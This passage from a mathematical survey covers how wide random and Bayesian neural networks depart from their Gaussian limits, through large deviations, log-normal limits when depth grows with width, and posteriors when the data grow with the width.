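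The exponent alone gives a poor estimate of the probability. At n = 100, e^(−31.4) is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a saddlepoint approximation, which refines Cramér's theorem by including the factor in front of the exponential, gives 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The table uses this approximation for the network and compares it with the Gaussian limit and two Edgeworth expansions at n = 100.

| Event | Network | Gaussian | With the 1/n term | With the 1/n² terms too |
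|---|---|---|---|---|
| f > 3 | 1.83 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.85 × 10⁻³ | 1.82 × 10⁻³ |
| f > 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| f > 10 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The Edgeworth terms work well at 3, and at 5 the expansion needs both orders. At 10 they remove little of the error. Expanding the rate for a fixed threshold x explains why:

nI(x/√n) = x²/2 − 5x⁴/(8n) + ….

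The true tail is therefore larger than the Gaussian tail by a factor of roughly exp(5x⁴/(8n)) when x is much smaller than √n. An Edgeworth expansion replaces this exponential with the first few terms of its power series, so it is accurate only while x⁴/n is small.

### How a rare output arises

The same rate follows from the form f = √S·N, in which an output near a√n can come from a large Gaussian factor N, a large conditional variance S or both. If S is near s, then N must be near a√(n/s), which costs a²/(2s) in the exponent. Since S is also an average of n independent terms, Cramér's theorem gives the cost J(s) of a value near s. The total rate is the cheapest combination:

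I(a) = min over s of [J(s) + a²/(2s)].

For a = 1, the minimum is at s ≈ 2.10, where N contributes 0.238 to the rate and S contributes 0.076. Networks that produce an output near √n thus tend to have about twice the usual conditional variance. About 57% of their hidden units are active, instead of half, and the squared pre-activations of the active units average 1.83 instead of 1. The Gaussian limit fixes S at 1, so the whole deviation comes from N and the rate is 0.5. J(0) = log 2 because every unit is inactive with probability 2^(−n).

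### Carrying the rate through the layers

In a deep network, the conditional covariance matrices S₁, …, S_L of the hidden layers at a fixed list of inputs form a Markov chain. Lee and colleagues used this chain to derive the limit. Given S_(ℓ−1) = q, S_ℓ is an average over independent units, so Cramér's theorem gives a rate function J(s | q) for the transition from q to s.

Two general results combine the steps. Chaganty's theorem, from 1997, allows the costs to be added. It requires the conditional large deviation result to hold along every sequence q_n that tends to q, and J(s | q) must never exceed the limit of its values at nearby points. The contraction principle then gives the rate of a final result as the cost of the cheapest way to produce it. For one output evaluated at k inputs, with the values divided by √n and collected in a vector y, the rate is

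I(y) = min over S₁, …, S_L of [Σ_ℓ J(S_ℓ | S_(ℓ−1)) + ½ yᵀ S_L⁻¹ y].

S₀ is the fixed covariance of the first layer's pre-activations. If S_L is singular, the last term is infinite unless y lies in the range of S_L.

For a ReLU network at one input without biases, the cost of a step depends only on the ratio s/q. At the minimum all L ratios are equal, which reduces the problem to one equation for u:

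u(u − 1) [2u³/(1 + u)]^L = a²,

I_L(a) = (L + 1)u(u − 1)/2 − L log((1 + u)/2).

For a = 1, the rate is 0.314 with one hidden layer, 0.243 with two and 0.203 with three. The Gaussian rate is 0.5 at every depth, so at width 100 the Gaussian exponent is too large by about 19, 26 and 30. If one layer is much wider than the others, for example with n² units where the others have n, its conditional variance does not fluctuate appreciably on this scale. A network with widths n and n² therefore has the same rate as a network with one hidden layer, 0.314.

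### Which networks the theorems cover

Under a large deviation principle with speed n and rate function I, P(X_n ∈ B) is roughly exp(−n inf_B I) for large n, where inf_B I is the infimum of I over B. More precisely, the lower and upper limits of (1/n) log P(X_n ∈ B) as n → ∞ lie between −inf I over the interior of B and −inf I over its closure.

*Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, 2024) proves large deviation principles for the outputs of deep networks with Gaussian weights, using the chain of conditional covariances. The speed is the width of the narrowest layer, up to constant factors. The main theorem covers finitely many inputs but requires a continuous, bounded activation function. Boundedness makes every Laplace transform in the proof finite. A separate result covers deep ReLU networks with a single input. For networks with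 one hidden layer, the activation function can be any function of at most linear growth, and the result extends to the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

For ReLU, the Laplace transform of a squared hidden value is infinite beyond a certain point, and the Gärtner–Ellis theorem then requires the slope of the transform's logarithm to tend to infinity at that point. ReLU satisfies this condition, but some functions of linear growth do not, such as the function that equals x − 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise (Vogel, 2024, *Large deviations of Gaussian neural networks with ReLU activation*). Vogel instead applied Cramér's theorem at a fixed covariance q and showed that replacing q with a nearby q_n changes the average negligibly, even on the exponential scale. This extends the result to finitely many inputs and to asymptotically linear activation functions, including ReLU.

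Linear growth of the activation function is the critical case. With the activation function z², which grows faster, one hidden unit whose output weight v and input z make vz² of order n is enough to push the output above √n. This happens with probability about exp(−cn^(2/3)) for some constant c > 0. That probability decays more slowly than exp(−an) for any a > 0, so no large deviation principle with speed n and a nontrivial rate function can hold.

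Vogel also gives a power series for the logarithm of the ReLU Laplace transform at several inputs, but the printed formula omits a factor of 1/(2√π) for each input that appears in a term. For one input of variance 1, for example, the first coefficient is printed as √π but should be E max(z, 0)² = 1/2. The formula also assumes uncorrelated pre-activations. This is a restriction because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the pre-activations to remove correlations changes the result.

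In *Functional large deviations for wide deep neural networks with Gaussian initialization and Lipschitz activations*, Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (January 2026) extended the principle to the network as a whole function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Their result holds for any activation function with bounded slope, including ReLU. They also repaired a gap in Vogel's proof, where an inequality used to establish the condition on J(s | q) can fail. To pass from finitely many inputs to the whole function, they showed that for any M, f/√n lies in some compact set of continuous functions except with probability below exp(−Mn). The rate of a function is then the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the rate of its values at those inputs.

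This theorem gives the rate for the maximum of a network over a region. For the example network, every input on the unit sphere has the same rate I(a), so the lowest rate among functions whose maximum reaches a is also I(a). The probability that the maximum over the sphere exceeds √n therefore has the same exponent, −0.314n, as the probability for one fixed input. The dimension of the sphere affects only the factor multiplying the exponential.

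Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch (2026), in *LDP for the covariance process in fully connected neural networks*, proved a large deviation principle for the conditional covariance as a function of two inputs. Their growth condition on the activation function excludes ReLU. They also derived large deviation principles for Bayesian posteriors with Gaussian observation noise, both in the usual scaling and in the mean-field scaling, which divides the output by a further √n.

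Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, proved the corresponding result for convolutional networks as the number of channels grows. It holds for finitely many inputs and for a class of activation and pooling operations that includes ReLU. The posterior given a fixed dataset has the same rate function as the prior, because conditioning on the data multiplies the probability of each covariance matrix by a likelihood factor that does not depend on n. The effect of this factor on (1/n) log P vanishes as n grows, but the data can still change the probability of a rare event by a large constant factor.

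These results describe random networks or exact posteriors. *Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks* (Hirsch and Willhalm, 2024) instead studies networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with a quadratic loss. Large deviations for the training of deeper networks remain largely an open problem.

### Moderate deviations

Moderately rare outputs lie between those of order 1, where the central limit theorem applies, and those of order √n. For any sequence a_n that tends to zero while n·a_n tends to infinity, Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi proved that √a_n f satisfies a large deviation principle with speed 1/a_n and the Gaussian rate y²/(2K) for one output at one input. This result holds under the same conditions as their large deviation theorem and includes deep ReLU networks at one input. The conditional covariance stays at its limit because the probability that it moves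 by a fixed amount decays exponentially in n, much faster than the probabilities of these outputs, which decay exponentially in 1/a_n.

For the example network, log P(f > x) is therefore −x²/2 to leading order whenever x grows more slowly than √n. But a small relative error in the logarithm can be a large error in the probability. At n = 1,000,000 and x = 100, the Gaussian exponent is −5,000 and the true one is about −4,940, an error of about 1%, but the Gaussian probability is too small by a factor of about e^60. The ratio of the two probabilities tends to 1 only if x grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 32 at this width.

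Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi note that moderate deviation estimates also follow from bounds on the cumulants by a classical theory. Applying this theory to deep networks would require explicit constants in those bounds, but Hanin's estimates give only the order of the bounds in n.

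## Handling depth that grows with width

The results so far mostly hold the depth fixed while the width grows. If the depth grows too, each layer becomes nearly deterministic, but the small random errors of many layers multiply, and the output need not become Gaussian. For a ReLU network at one input, the limit is a Gaussian whose variance is random and log-normal (its logarithm is Gaussian). This limit depends on the depth L and the width n only through L/n.

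### The log-normal limit

In the exact product form, the output of a deep version of the example network is a standard Gaussian N times √S, with S = R₁R₂⋯R_L and independent factors of mean 1 and variance 5/n. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log S = log R₁ + log R₂ + ⋯ + log R_L.

Write R = 1 + ε, so that log R ≈ ε − ε²/2. Each term then has mean −5/(2n) and variance 5/n, to leading order. With L = γn layers, the sum has mean −5γ/2 and variance 5γ. The distribution of each term changes with n, so the proof needs the version of the central limit theorem for such arrays. Its main condition holds because the fourth moments of the terms add up to order L/n², which vanishes. A factor R_ℓ is exactly zero with probability 2^(−n), but the probability that this happens in any of the L layers also vanishes. Therefore

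log S → N(−5γ/2, 5γ), and f → N exp(−5γ/4 + √(5γ/4) N′),

where N′ is a second, independent standard Gaussian. The negative mean of log S keeps the mean of S at 1.

For n = 100 and L = 20, γ is 0.2 and log S is approximately Gaussian with mean −0.5 and variance 1. The output exceeds 3 in absolute value with probability about 1.5%, compared with 0.27% for a standard Gaussian. The table compares the kurtosis at width 100 with two approximations. The Gaussian kurtosis is 3 at every depth.

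| Hidden layers | L/n | Exact kurtosis | Log-normal limit, 3e^(5L/n) | First-order correction, 3 + 15L/n | Median of S in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 3.83 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 7.96 | 8.15 | 6 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1 | 394 | 445 | 18 | 0.08 |

The first-order correction fails at large L/n because later cumulants do not become small relative to earlier ones. In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, Nica and Ortmann likewise identify L/n, rather than 1/n, as the expansion's small parameter, and once it is of order one, every order contributes at the same size. When L/n is small, the He₄ term gives a total variation distance from the Gaussian of about 0.875L/n. Keeping this distance below 0.01 requires a width of about 88 times the depth. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n_ℓ over the layers replaces L/n.

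### Three growth rates and the problem with moments

Noci and colleagues let the depth grow as L = c + γn^b, for constants c, γ and b, and computed the limit of every even moment:

- For b < 1, the moment of order 2k tends to the Gaussian value, (2k − 1)!!. The output therefore converges in distribution to a Gaussian, as it does at fixed depth.
- For b = 1, the limit is (2k − 1)!! exp(5γk(k − 1)/2), the moment of a Gaussian with log-normal variance.
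- For b > 1, every even moment beyond the second diverges, while the variance stays at 1.

As L/n grows without limit, the output tends to zero in probability, even though its higher moments diverge. The mean of log S, −5L/(2n), falls much faster than its standard deviation, √(5L/n), grows, so S tends to zero in probability and takes the output with it. The variance stays at 1 only because a few rare networks have very large outputs. At L = n, about 1.3% of networks account for half of the variance.

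For b = 1, convergence of the moments does not prove convergence in distribution, because other distributions could have the same moments. Noci and colleagues knew of no result on whether this one is unique. A classical counterexample for the log-normal distribution shows that it is not. Let g be the limiting density of S, and define

h(s) = g(s) [1 + sin(2π(log s + 5γ/2)/(5γ))].

Multiplying g by s^k shifts the Gaussian density of log s by 5γk, up to a constant factor. This shift is k periods of the sine, so the sine still averages to zero, and h has the same moments as g. If S has density h instead of g, the product of √S and an independent standard Gaussian has the same moments as the limit of f. The two distributions differ because the characteristic function E exp(−t²S/2) is a Laplace transform of S and so determines the law of S. At γ = 0.2, the probability that S lies between 0.61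 and 1 is 0.19 under g and 0.31 under h.

Noci and colleagues nevertheless found support for the log-normal limit in simulations. They drew 10,000 networks of width 100 at each of several depths up to 50, and the limit closely matched both the simulated density and the simulated distribution function.

### Central limit theorems for the logarithm

A central limit theorem for log S avoids the moment problem. If log S converges in distribution, then E exp(−t²S/2) converges for every t, because exp(−t²S/2) is a bounded continuous function of log S. Lévy's continuity theorem then gives the limiting distribution of f. For Gaussian weights, the argument is short because the factors R_ℓ are independent.

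Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved the result for much more general weights. They require symmetric weights with all moments finite and no single value of positive probability. By symmetry, a ReLU network without biases has the same output norm at a fixed input as a product of random matrices in which each unit is switched off independently with probability 1/2. For an input u of unit length, log S is then approximately N(−β/2, β), with

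β = 5 Σ_ℓ 1/n_ℓ + 2(μ₄ − 3) Σ_i u_i⁴/n₁,

where μ₄ is the fourth moment of a weight with variance 1. The second term comes only from the first layer and vanishes as that layer widens, so the limit is the same for all these weight distributions.

With non-Gaussian weights, the change in the norm at one layer depends on the direction of the previous layer's vector, so the terms of log S are no longer independent. Hanin and Nica use a central limit theorem for martingales, which are sums whose next term has mean zero given the past. The theorem requires the individual terms to be small and the sum of their conditional variances to concentrate around β. Their bound on the error in P(log S ≤ a) is of order (Σ_ℓ 1/n_ℓ²)^(1/5). With L = γn, this is of order n^(−1/5), or about 0.4 at width 100, ignoring constants. For Gaussian weights, the actual error is of order 1/n. At n = 100 and L = 20, log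 S has mean −0.51 and variance 1.04, close to the limiting values of −0.5 and 1.

Summing over paths also gives the moments and explains the factor 5. The k-th moment of the squared norm is a sum over k paths through the network. In a layer of width n, two of the paths meet at the same unit with probability about k(k − 1)/(2n), which multiplies the contribution by 6. The layer therefore multiplies the moment by about 1 + (6 − 1)k(k − 1)/(2n), or 1 + 5/n for k = 2.

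The theorem also applies to the network's derivative with respect to its input, even when the network has biases. The length of this derivative in a fixed direction has the same approximately log-normal distribution, so L/n also measures how strongly gradients fluctuate at the start of training.

The result is specific to letting depth and width grow together. If the width goes to infinity first, log S tends to 0 at every depth and the output is Gaussian. If the depth goes to infinity first, log S tends to −∞, because each log R_ℓ has a negative mean. (Hanin and Nica print this limit as ∞, without the minus sign.)

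### Residual networks

A residual network, or ResNet, adds a multiple of each layer's input to its output:

z^(ℓ) = αz^(ℓ−1) + λ√(2/n) W^(ℓ) max(z^(ℓ−1), 0).

The first term is called a skip connection. Choosing α² + λ² = 1 keeps the variance roughly constant. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2021) derives a log-normal limit for these networks at one input when L/n tends to a constant. If there were no other effects, each layer would add (5λ⁴ + 4α²λ²)/n to the variance of log S. With α = λ = 1/√2, this is 2.25/n, less than half the value for an ordinary ReLU network.

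Skip connections add two complications. First, each layer keeps part of the previous layer's values, so mostly the same units stay active from one layer to the next, and the random errors of nearby layers are positively correlated. By the formula in the paper, these correlations add about 3.2L/n to the variance of log S when α = λ = 1/√2, bringing the total to about 5.4L/n, slightly more than the 5L/n of an ordinary ReLU network. Second, slightly fewer than half of the units are active, which Li and colleagues call hypoactivation. The deficit is only of order 1/n in each layer, but it shifts the mean of log S by order L/n.

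The proof assumes a conjecture that the direction of each layer's vector is uniformly random up to a relative error of order 1/n. Simulations support the conjecture, and the proof's predictions closely match simulated networks of width 100. At L/n = 0.1, the log-normal prediction already differs visibly from the Gaussian one.

Li and colleagues also proposed a Balanced ResNet, which applies either max(z, 0) or max(−z, 0) at each unit, depending on a fixed random sign. This removes the correlations and the hypoactivation, and the limit theorem no longer depends on the conjecture. With α = λ = 1/√2 and L = n, the limiting kurtosis is about 28, compared with 445 for an ordinary ReLU network.

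### Infinite depth at a fixed width

If the random part of each residual layer shrinks with depth, L/n no longer controls the limit. Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, studied the network

Y_ℓ = Y_(ℓ−1) + L^(−1/2) W^(ℓ) σ(Y_(ℓ−1)),

with Gaussian weights of variance 1/n. As L tends to infinity at fixed width, the layers converge to a continuous random path X_t that solves the stochastic differential equation

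dX_t = n^(−1/2) ‖σ(X_t)‖ dB_t, for t between 0 and 1,

where B_t is Brownian motion. The distribution of X₁ depends on the activation function. With one ReLU unit, a positive starting value X₀ becomes X₀ exp(−1/2 + N), a log-normal variable, while a negative one never changes. Hayou also constructs an activation function for which a transformed version of X_t has a Gaussian distribution.

For wider ReLU networks, the squared norm of σ(X_t) behaves approximately like a log-normal process. When k of the n units in a layer are active, its logarithm drifts at the rate (k − 2)/n. Given that at least one unit is active at the start, the average number active then is 1.71 at width 3 and 2.13 at width 4. This accounts for Hayou's finding that the logarithm tends to fall at widths up to 3 and to grow from width 4. If at least one unit is active at the start, then with probability 1 there is always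 at least one active unit, whereas the output of an ordinary ReLU network of fixed width is exactly zero with probability tending to 1 as the depth grows.

The limit is again Gaussian if the depth goes to infinity first and then the width. For ReLU, the variance q per unit then satisfies dq/dt = q/2, so it grows by a factor of √e ≈ 1.65. If the width goes to infinity first, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(2L), which also gives a factor of √e as the depth L goes to infinity. More generally, the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits commute for suitably scaled ResNets, according to *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

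### General activation functions and weights

For other activation functions, *Wide neural networks with general weights* proves a central limit theorem with growing depth. It covers any activation function of bounded slope, general weights whose moments do not grow too fast, and Gaussian biases. The output at one input converges to the Gaussian limit if

L ≤ ((1/2 − δ) log₂ n)^(1/3)

for some δ between 0 and 1/2. The error is then of order n^(−δ) in W₁ and in P(f ≤ a). For several inputs, the same depth condition gives the same rate in convex distance, under further conditions on the kernel and on the average slope of the activation function.

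At a width of a million, the condition permits only two hidden layers, and ten layers would require a width above 2^2000. This restriction comes from a constant in the error bound that grows like the exponential of L³, log factors included, rather than from a known change in the network's behaviour. For Gaussian weights, the same paper obtains an error of order √(L/n) for linear and ReLU networks that preserve variance, so the error goes to zero whenever depth grows more slowly than width.

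For some activation functions, errors do not accumulate over all layers. Fluctuations from earlier layers fade when the factor χ in the cumulant recursion stays below 1. Likewise, in the bounds for bounded activation functions, the contribution of early layers decays geometrically when 6C_W < πC_b. For a step function, only the width of the last hidden layer matters, because the function's output does not depend on the scale of its input.

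### Several inputs

At several inputs, an ordinary ReLU network also loses the differences between them. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, tracked the angle θ between the hidden vectors of two inputs. For small angles and wide layers, the logarithm of sin²θ falls at each layer by

2θ/(3π) + 2/n

on average, with variance about 8/n. The infinite-width limit keeps only the first term, which makes the angle shrink as 3π/L. The second term dominates once θ is below 3π/n, after roughly n layers, and the angle then shrinks exponentially. Ignoring the fluctuations, the two terms together give θ ≈ 3π/(n(e^(L/n) − 1)). At n = 100 and L = 300 this is 0.005, compared with 0.031 in the infinite-width limit.

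Jakub and Nica checked their prediction on 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated distribution of log sin²θ from the predicted one.

When L/n tends to any positive constant, the correlation between the hidden vectors therefore tends to 1. The outputs at all inputs of unit length tend to the same random number, so the limit at one input determines the joint limit.

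A nontrivial joint limit requires an activation function that changes with the width. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, use a "shaped" ReLU that approaches the identity function, for example with slope 1 for positive inputs and 1 − 1/√n for negative ones. The mean change in the correlation ρ at each layer is then

(1/n) [(√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ)/(2π) − ρ(1 − ρ²)/2],

which accumulates to order one over n layers. The first term is the infinite-width prediction, and the second comes from the random fluctuations. At ρ = 0.3 the second term is the larger one, so the correlation falls on average, although the infinite-width theory predicts a rise. If the two slopes differ by much more than n^(−1/2), the correlation tends to 1 as before, and if they differ by much less, the limit is that of a linear network. At the right scaling, the conditional covariance matrix converges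 to the solution of a stochastic differential equation, and the outputs are Gaussian given this random matrix. With n = L = 150 and an initial correlation of 0.3, the predicted distribution of the final correlation closely matched 8,192 simulated networks. The infinite-width theory predicts a single value with no spread.

The number of inputs can also grow. For a deep linear network with m inputs, the hidden covariance matrix Φ is multiplied on both sides by its own square root at each layer, with a random matrix close to the identity in between:

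Φ_(ℓ+1) = Φ_ℓ^(1/2) (ZᵀZ/n) Φ_ℓ^(1/2),

where Z is an n × m matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, start from the limit of this recursion when L/n tends to a constant and m is fixed. They show that the eigenvalues of Φ then behave like log-normal processes that repel one another. Each eigenvalue interacts with the m − 1 others, so the spread of the eigenvalues depends on Lm/n rather than L/n. As m grows, their distribution tends to the free log-normal law, the counterpart of the log-normal in the theory of large random matrices. The proof takes the limits in sequence, first in depth and width and then in m, and doesn't cover all three growing at once.

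With five layers of width 10,000 and 200 orthogonal inputs, L/n is only 0.0005, but Lm/n is 0.1. If all the eigenvalues start at 1, they stay there in the infinite-width limit, whereas under the free log-normal law they spread between about 0.50 and 1.80. This spread affects regression on the last hidden layer and the joint distribution of many outputs. For a single output of a linear network at m linearly independent inputs, the departure from a Gaussian also becomes detectable once Lm/n is of order one, but for a simpler reason. S varies by about √(2L/n), and it can be estimated from the m values of that output just as it can from m outputs at one input.

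## Handling many inputs with auxiliary-variable transforms

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the outputs at all inputs share a single random scale. With standard Gaussian weights, its outputs at P inputs x₁, …, x_P form the vector

f = √R g,

where g is a Gaussian vector with covariances K_ab = x_a·x_b, and R = (1/n) Σ_j v_j² is independent of g. Since nR has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, R has mean 1 and variance 2/n.

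If the inputs are linearly independent, the P outputs estimate R with a relative error of about √(2/P), so P must be at least comparable to n before a single draw of the network can reveal that R differs from 1. When P and n are both large, the total variation distance between f and its Gaussian limit depends only on P/n. It is about 0.002 at P = n/100, 0.17 at P = n and 0.52 at P = 10n. Each output is within 0.35/n of a Gaussian, but the whole vector is close to one only if P is much smaller than n. Bayesian inference conditions on all P training outputs at once, so it depends on their joint distribution.

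### Writing the output density as an integral

For nonlinear networks, physicists derive the joint distribution with auxiliary variables, and Helias and colleagues set out the method in detail. Take one hidden layer, write h_ja = σ(w_j·x_a) for the value of unit j at input a, and collect the values of unit j in a vector h_j. A Dirac delta, which puts all its weight at zero, enforces the network equation at each input. The output density is then

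p(f) = E Π_a δ(f_a − n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j h_ja),

where the average is over the weights.

The next step replaces each delta with its Fourier integral, δ(u) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−itu) dt. This introduces one conjugate variable t_a per input and gives

p(f) = (2π)^(−P) ∫ exp(−i t·f) φ(t) dt,

where φ is the joint characteristic function of the outputs. Averaging over the Gaussian output weights turns φ(t) into E exp(−½ tᵀSt), where S = (1/n) Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ is the conditional covariance.

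The exponent now contains products of the t's and the h's. To separate them, we introduce a matrix C, set it equal to S with another delta, and write that delta as a Fourier integral over a symmetric matrix nD. Physicists call this kind of step a Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. In its simplest form, the transform is the identity exp(−a²/2) = E exp(iaZ), with Z a standard Gaussian, which replaces a square by a linear term at the cost of one more variable. Given C, the integral over t yields a Gaussian density with covariance C, and the hidden units enter only through

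[E exp(i hᵀDh)]ⁿ,

because they are independent and identically distributed.

The last step is the saddle-point method. For large n, an integral of exp(−ng(x)) comes almost entirely from the neighbourhood of the minimum of g. Applied to D, the method gives C a density of roughly exp(−nJ(C)), where J is the rate function from Cramér's theorem for an average of n independent matrices. The output density becomes

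p(f) ≈ ∫ exp(−nJ(C) − ½ log det C − ½ fᵀC⁻¹f) dC,

up to a constant factor.

### A fixed number of inputs

If P stays fixed as n grows, only the term nJ(C) grows. J is zero at C = E hhᵀ = K and positive elsewhere, so the integral concentrates at C = K and the outputs become Gaussian with covariance K, which is the Gaussian-process limit. Conditioning on the hidden layer can make the argument rigorous, as in Hanin's proof, which uses the law of large numbers for S instead of the saddle point.

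For fixed data, the posterior converges too. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, assume that the labels depend on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, and that the likelihood ℓ is a bounded continuous function of those outputs. The posterior average of a bounded continuous function g of the outputs is

E[g(f) ℓ(f)] / E[ℓ(f)],

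where both averages are over the prior. Both are averages of bounded continuous functions, so they converge whenever the prior converges in distribution. The posterior therefore converges to the posterior of the Gaussian process, provided that the limit of the denominator is positive. Gaussian noise and softmax classification both satisfy the conditions. Convergence of the predictive mean and variance requires the corresponding prior averages to converge as well, since these functions are unbounded.

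Hron and colleagues checked the result on a small dataset by drawing networks from the prior and accepting each with a probability proportional to its likelihood. The networks had three hidden layers and erf activations. Of two million draws at each width, they accepted 3,187 at width 1, 6,796 at width 10, 8,348 at width 100 and 8,596 at width 1,000. The posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew. The acceptance rate estimates the average likelihood under the prior, which changed by only about 3% between the last two widths. The method suits only small datasets, because the average likelihood usually shrinks exponentially with P.

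The posterior of any fixed set of weights, excluding the output bias, also provably converges to its prior. The data change the function through many small changes in the output weights, while the hidden layer's covariance stays at K whatever the labels are. Edgeworth corrections reduce the posterior error at fixed P but do not cover the case where P grows with n.

### When the data grow with the width

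If P = αn for a constant α, the terms log det C and fᵀC⁻¹f grow as fast as nJ(C), so the data can move C away from K. The saddle-point approximation is also harder to justify, because C has P(P + 1)/2 independent entries and their combined fluctuations may not be negligible. One approach is to keep the full matrix C anyway and solve for its most probable value given the labels. This lets the covariance between any two inputs adapt to the labels, but it requires solving equations for P × P matrices.

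A linear network avoids the problem because R is the only auxiliary variable. Averaging over R gives the exact characteristic function

φ(t) = (1 + tᵀKt/n)^(−n/2)

for every n and P. Suppose that the labels y are the outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance s². Given the labels, the density of R is proportional to exp(−(n/2)U(R))/R, where

U(R) = R − log R + (1/n) log det(RK + s²I) + (1/n) yᵀ(RK + s²I)⁻¹y.

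*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proved the general form of this posterior for any depth, with one such scale per hidden layer. Since the integral is over one variable, the saddle-point method is justified as n grows, as long as the last two terms of U converge. This convergence is an assumption about the sequence of datasets.

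Without noise, the minimum of U has a closed form. Let c = yᵀK⁻¹y/P, which averages 1 when the labels are a draw from the Gaussian process. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives R² − (1 − α)R − αc = 0, so the posterior concentrates at

R* = ½ [1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αc)].

| P/n | R* for c = 0.5 | R* for c = 1 | R* for c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
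| 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.65 |

Helias and colleagues point out that R* has a direct meaning. It is the most probable squared length of the output weight vector after training, in the scaling where each weight has variance 1/n. (Their equation for it with noise, in the case of one hidden layer, omits a factor of 1/2 from the trace term.)

The predictions are those of a Gaussian process with kernel R*K. Without noise, R* cancels from the predictive mean, so the mean equals that of the infinite network, but R* still multiplies the predictive variance. A finite network therefore has lower expected test error than its Gaussian-process limit if c < 1, and higher if c > 1.

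R* can be very improbable under the prior. With P = n = 1,000 and c = 2, the exact prior probability that R exceeds R* = 1.41 is roughly e^(−37), while the central limit theorem for R gives roughly e^(−46). Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that any approximation to the prior must be accurate for such large deviations of R, because the likelihood adds one constraint per data point and pushes the posterior into the tail of the prior.

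The labels can also change R at fixed P if the network's output is divided by a further √n and the noise variance by n. In this mean-field scaling, an output of order 1 is a rare event under the prior, and Bassetti and colleagues derive the value of R at which the posterior concentrates. For one hidden layer and no noise, this value solves R² − R − yᵀK⁻¹y = 0. Their printed rate function subtracts the label term but should add it, because with the minus sign the function tends to −∞ as R tends to zero and has no minimum.

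### Gaussian equivalence for nonlinear networks

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, extend the linear result to nonlinear activation functions. For one hidden layer, the exact characteristic function is

φ(t) = [E exp(−q²/2)]ⁿ, where q = n^(−1/2) Σ_a t_a σ(z_a),

and z_a is the pre-activation of a single unit at input a. The sum in q runs over the inputs, whereas the sum in the usual central limit theorem for networks runs over the units. If q is Gaussian with mean zero, its variance is tᵀKt/n, where K is now the kernel of the nonlinear network. The bracket then equals (1 + tᵀKt/n)^(−1/2), and φ has the same form as for a linear network. Replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance is called Gaussian equivalence.

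The terms of q are dependent because all the z_a use the same input weights. The Breuer–Major theorem is a central limit theorem for sums of dependent terms F(z_i), where z₁, z₂, … is a stationary Gaussian sequence with correlations C(k) at distance k, and F has mean zero and finite variance. The Hermite rank r of F is the lowest degree in its Hermite polynomial expansion. If Σ_k |C(k)|^r is finite, then N^(−1/2) Σ_i F(z_i) tends to a Gaussian. For example, with correlations that decay like k^(−0.6), the theorem applies to F(z) = z² − 1, which has rank 2, but not to F(z) = z, which has rank 1. A later version by Bardet and Surgailis allows non-stationary sequences and a different function for each term, so it covers the factors t_a.

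The conditions limit how P may grow with the input dimension n₀. For inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates, the correlations between different inputs are of order n₀^(−1/2), so the sum of |C_ab|^r over P inputs is of order P n₀^(−r/2). For activation functions of rank 1, such as erf, the conditions therefore require P to be at most of order √n₀, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 image. Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic. The linear function also has rank 1, yet its formula is exact at any P, and they derive the same kind of result for x + x² without using the theorem.

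A bigger gap is that the theorem applies only to suitable sequences of t, while the output density is an integral over all t. If only one t_a is nonzero, q has a single term and is not Gaussian. For example, with the activation function sign(z), which is +1 or −1, S is exactly 1 at one input. The output is then exactly Gaussian at every width, but Gaussian equivalence gives it a fourth cumulant of 6/n. This error arises because Gaussian equivalence omits the fourth cumulant of the sum of random signs given the output weights, which is about −6/n and cancels the 6/n from the fluctuation of R.

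Pacelli and colleagues assume that such special t contribute negligibly when P and n are large, and conjecture that their result for one hidden layer is exact in that limit. Bassetti and colleagues call the justification heuristic. Proofs cover only linear networks, at every n and P, and nonlinear networks in the limit of large n at fixed P.

ReLU has a nonzero mean, so q does too, and the formula needs further justification. Baglioni and colleagues observe that the mean m adds a term mmᵀ to K, with an eigenvalue of order P. In the integral for the label density, this large eigenvalue suppresses any t with a sizeable component along m, so the mean of q has no effect in the limit. They found small differences only at P of about 50.

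### Why the outputs are not Student-t

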